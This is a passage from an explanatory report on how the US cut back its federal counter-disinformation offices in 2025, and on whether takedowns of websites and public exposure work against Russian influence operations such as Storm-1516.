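In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back most of the federal offices that dealt with foreign disinformation. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put its election disinformation staff on leave. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its funding, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced it. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

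The administration's main reason was free speech. Rubio said the State Department's office had been used to silence Americans. InfluenceWatch's *The Twitter Files* quotes the law professor Jonathan Turley's legal argument that the government "cannot do indirectly what it is prohibited from doing directly". On this view, a platform may feel pressured to remove a post that the FBI reports, even though the government could not lawfully order the removal.

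Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a research partnership that DiResta helped run. DiResta disputes this. She says the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers considered nine worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what they received. None of the tips asked for anything to be removed. DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the documents, so readers can check her account. Her figures cover only one office and one election.

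The free-speech argument is much weaker against public warnings. When federal agencies said in 2024 that Russians had made the Pennsylvania ballot video, they gave people more information without stopping anyone from sharing the video. The closures affected the staff who issued such warnings as well as those who contacted platforms. Rogers herself has praised "counterspeech and exposure", and a State Department contractor has since advertised for researchers to investigate foreign propaganda for her organisation.

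Researchers filled part of the gap before the 2026 midterms, but they do not have the agencies' access to intelligence.

### Taking down websites

Taking away a website's address can interrupt the operation, at least briefly. When the provider Njalla took over DC Weekly's address, Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise complained in a Telegram channel associated with them, according to Gnida Project. The loss mattered because DC Weekly had an archive and some readers.

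A determined owner can replace a lost web address within hours. REST Media, the site linked to Rybar that Storm-1516's influencers promoted, lost its address around 31 October 2025, and somebody registered a new one the same day. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes Doppelganger's operators doing much the same and reports that Russian operators often carry on after disruption.

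Taking down a site disrupts Storm-1516 less now that its operators usually build a new one for each story. The story about Macron and Epstein, for instance, had already spread widely when its site went offline. Takedowns are probably most useful before an election, when the operators have prepared a large network but not yet used all of it. Such a takedown may have happened in Moldova, though it is unclear who was responsible for the sites' disappearance there.

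### Whether exposure works or spreads the fake

France exposes Storm-1516 more openly than most governments. VIGINUM publishes technical reports that name websites and people, and the foreign ministry answers individual fakes through its French Response account on X. Volunteers can expose fakes faster, as Gnida Project did with the Sherrod Brown fake.

Exposure causes problems for the operators. Vesna Veizovic, a Serbian blogger, admitted her central role in REST Media after researchers published evidence of it. But the operators also learn from what investigators publish, and have corrected technical mistakes that exposed their websites.

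A rebuttal can also publicize the fake. The operators may even welcome that, judging by the campaign reports that Sofiya Zakharova passed on. Some readers may remember the villa story but forget that it was false. DiResta also warns that politicians can use a small foreign network as an excuse to dismiss real public anger. X's announcement about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts led some people to claim that China had manufactured American opposition to data centres, although only about 200 of the accounts had posted on the subject.

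Nobody has reliably measured whether exposing Storm-1516's stories spreads them further. The first version of the Egyptian villa story died down after a denial, which is some evidence that an early, specific rebuttal can help. When almost nobody has seen a fake, warning the platform and the person targeted makes more sense than publishing a rebuttal. Once a fake has a large audience, a rebuttal adds much less to its publicity.
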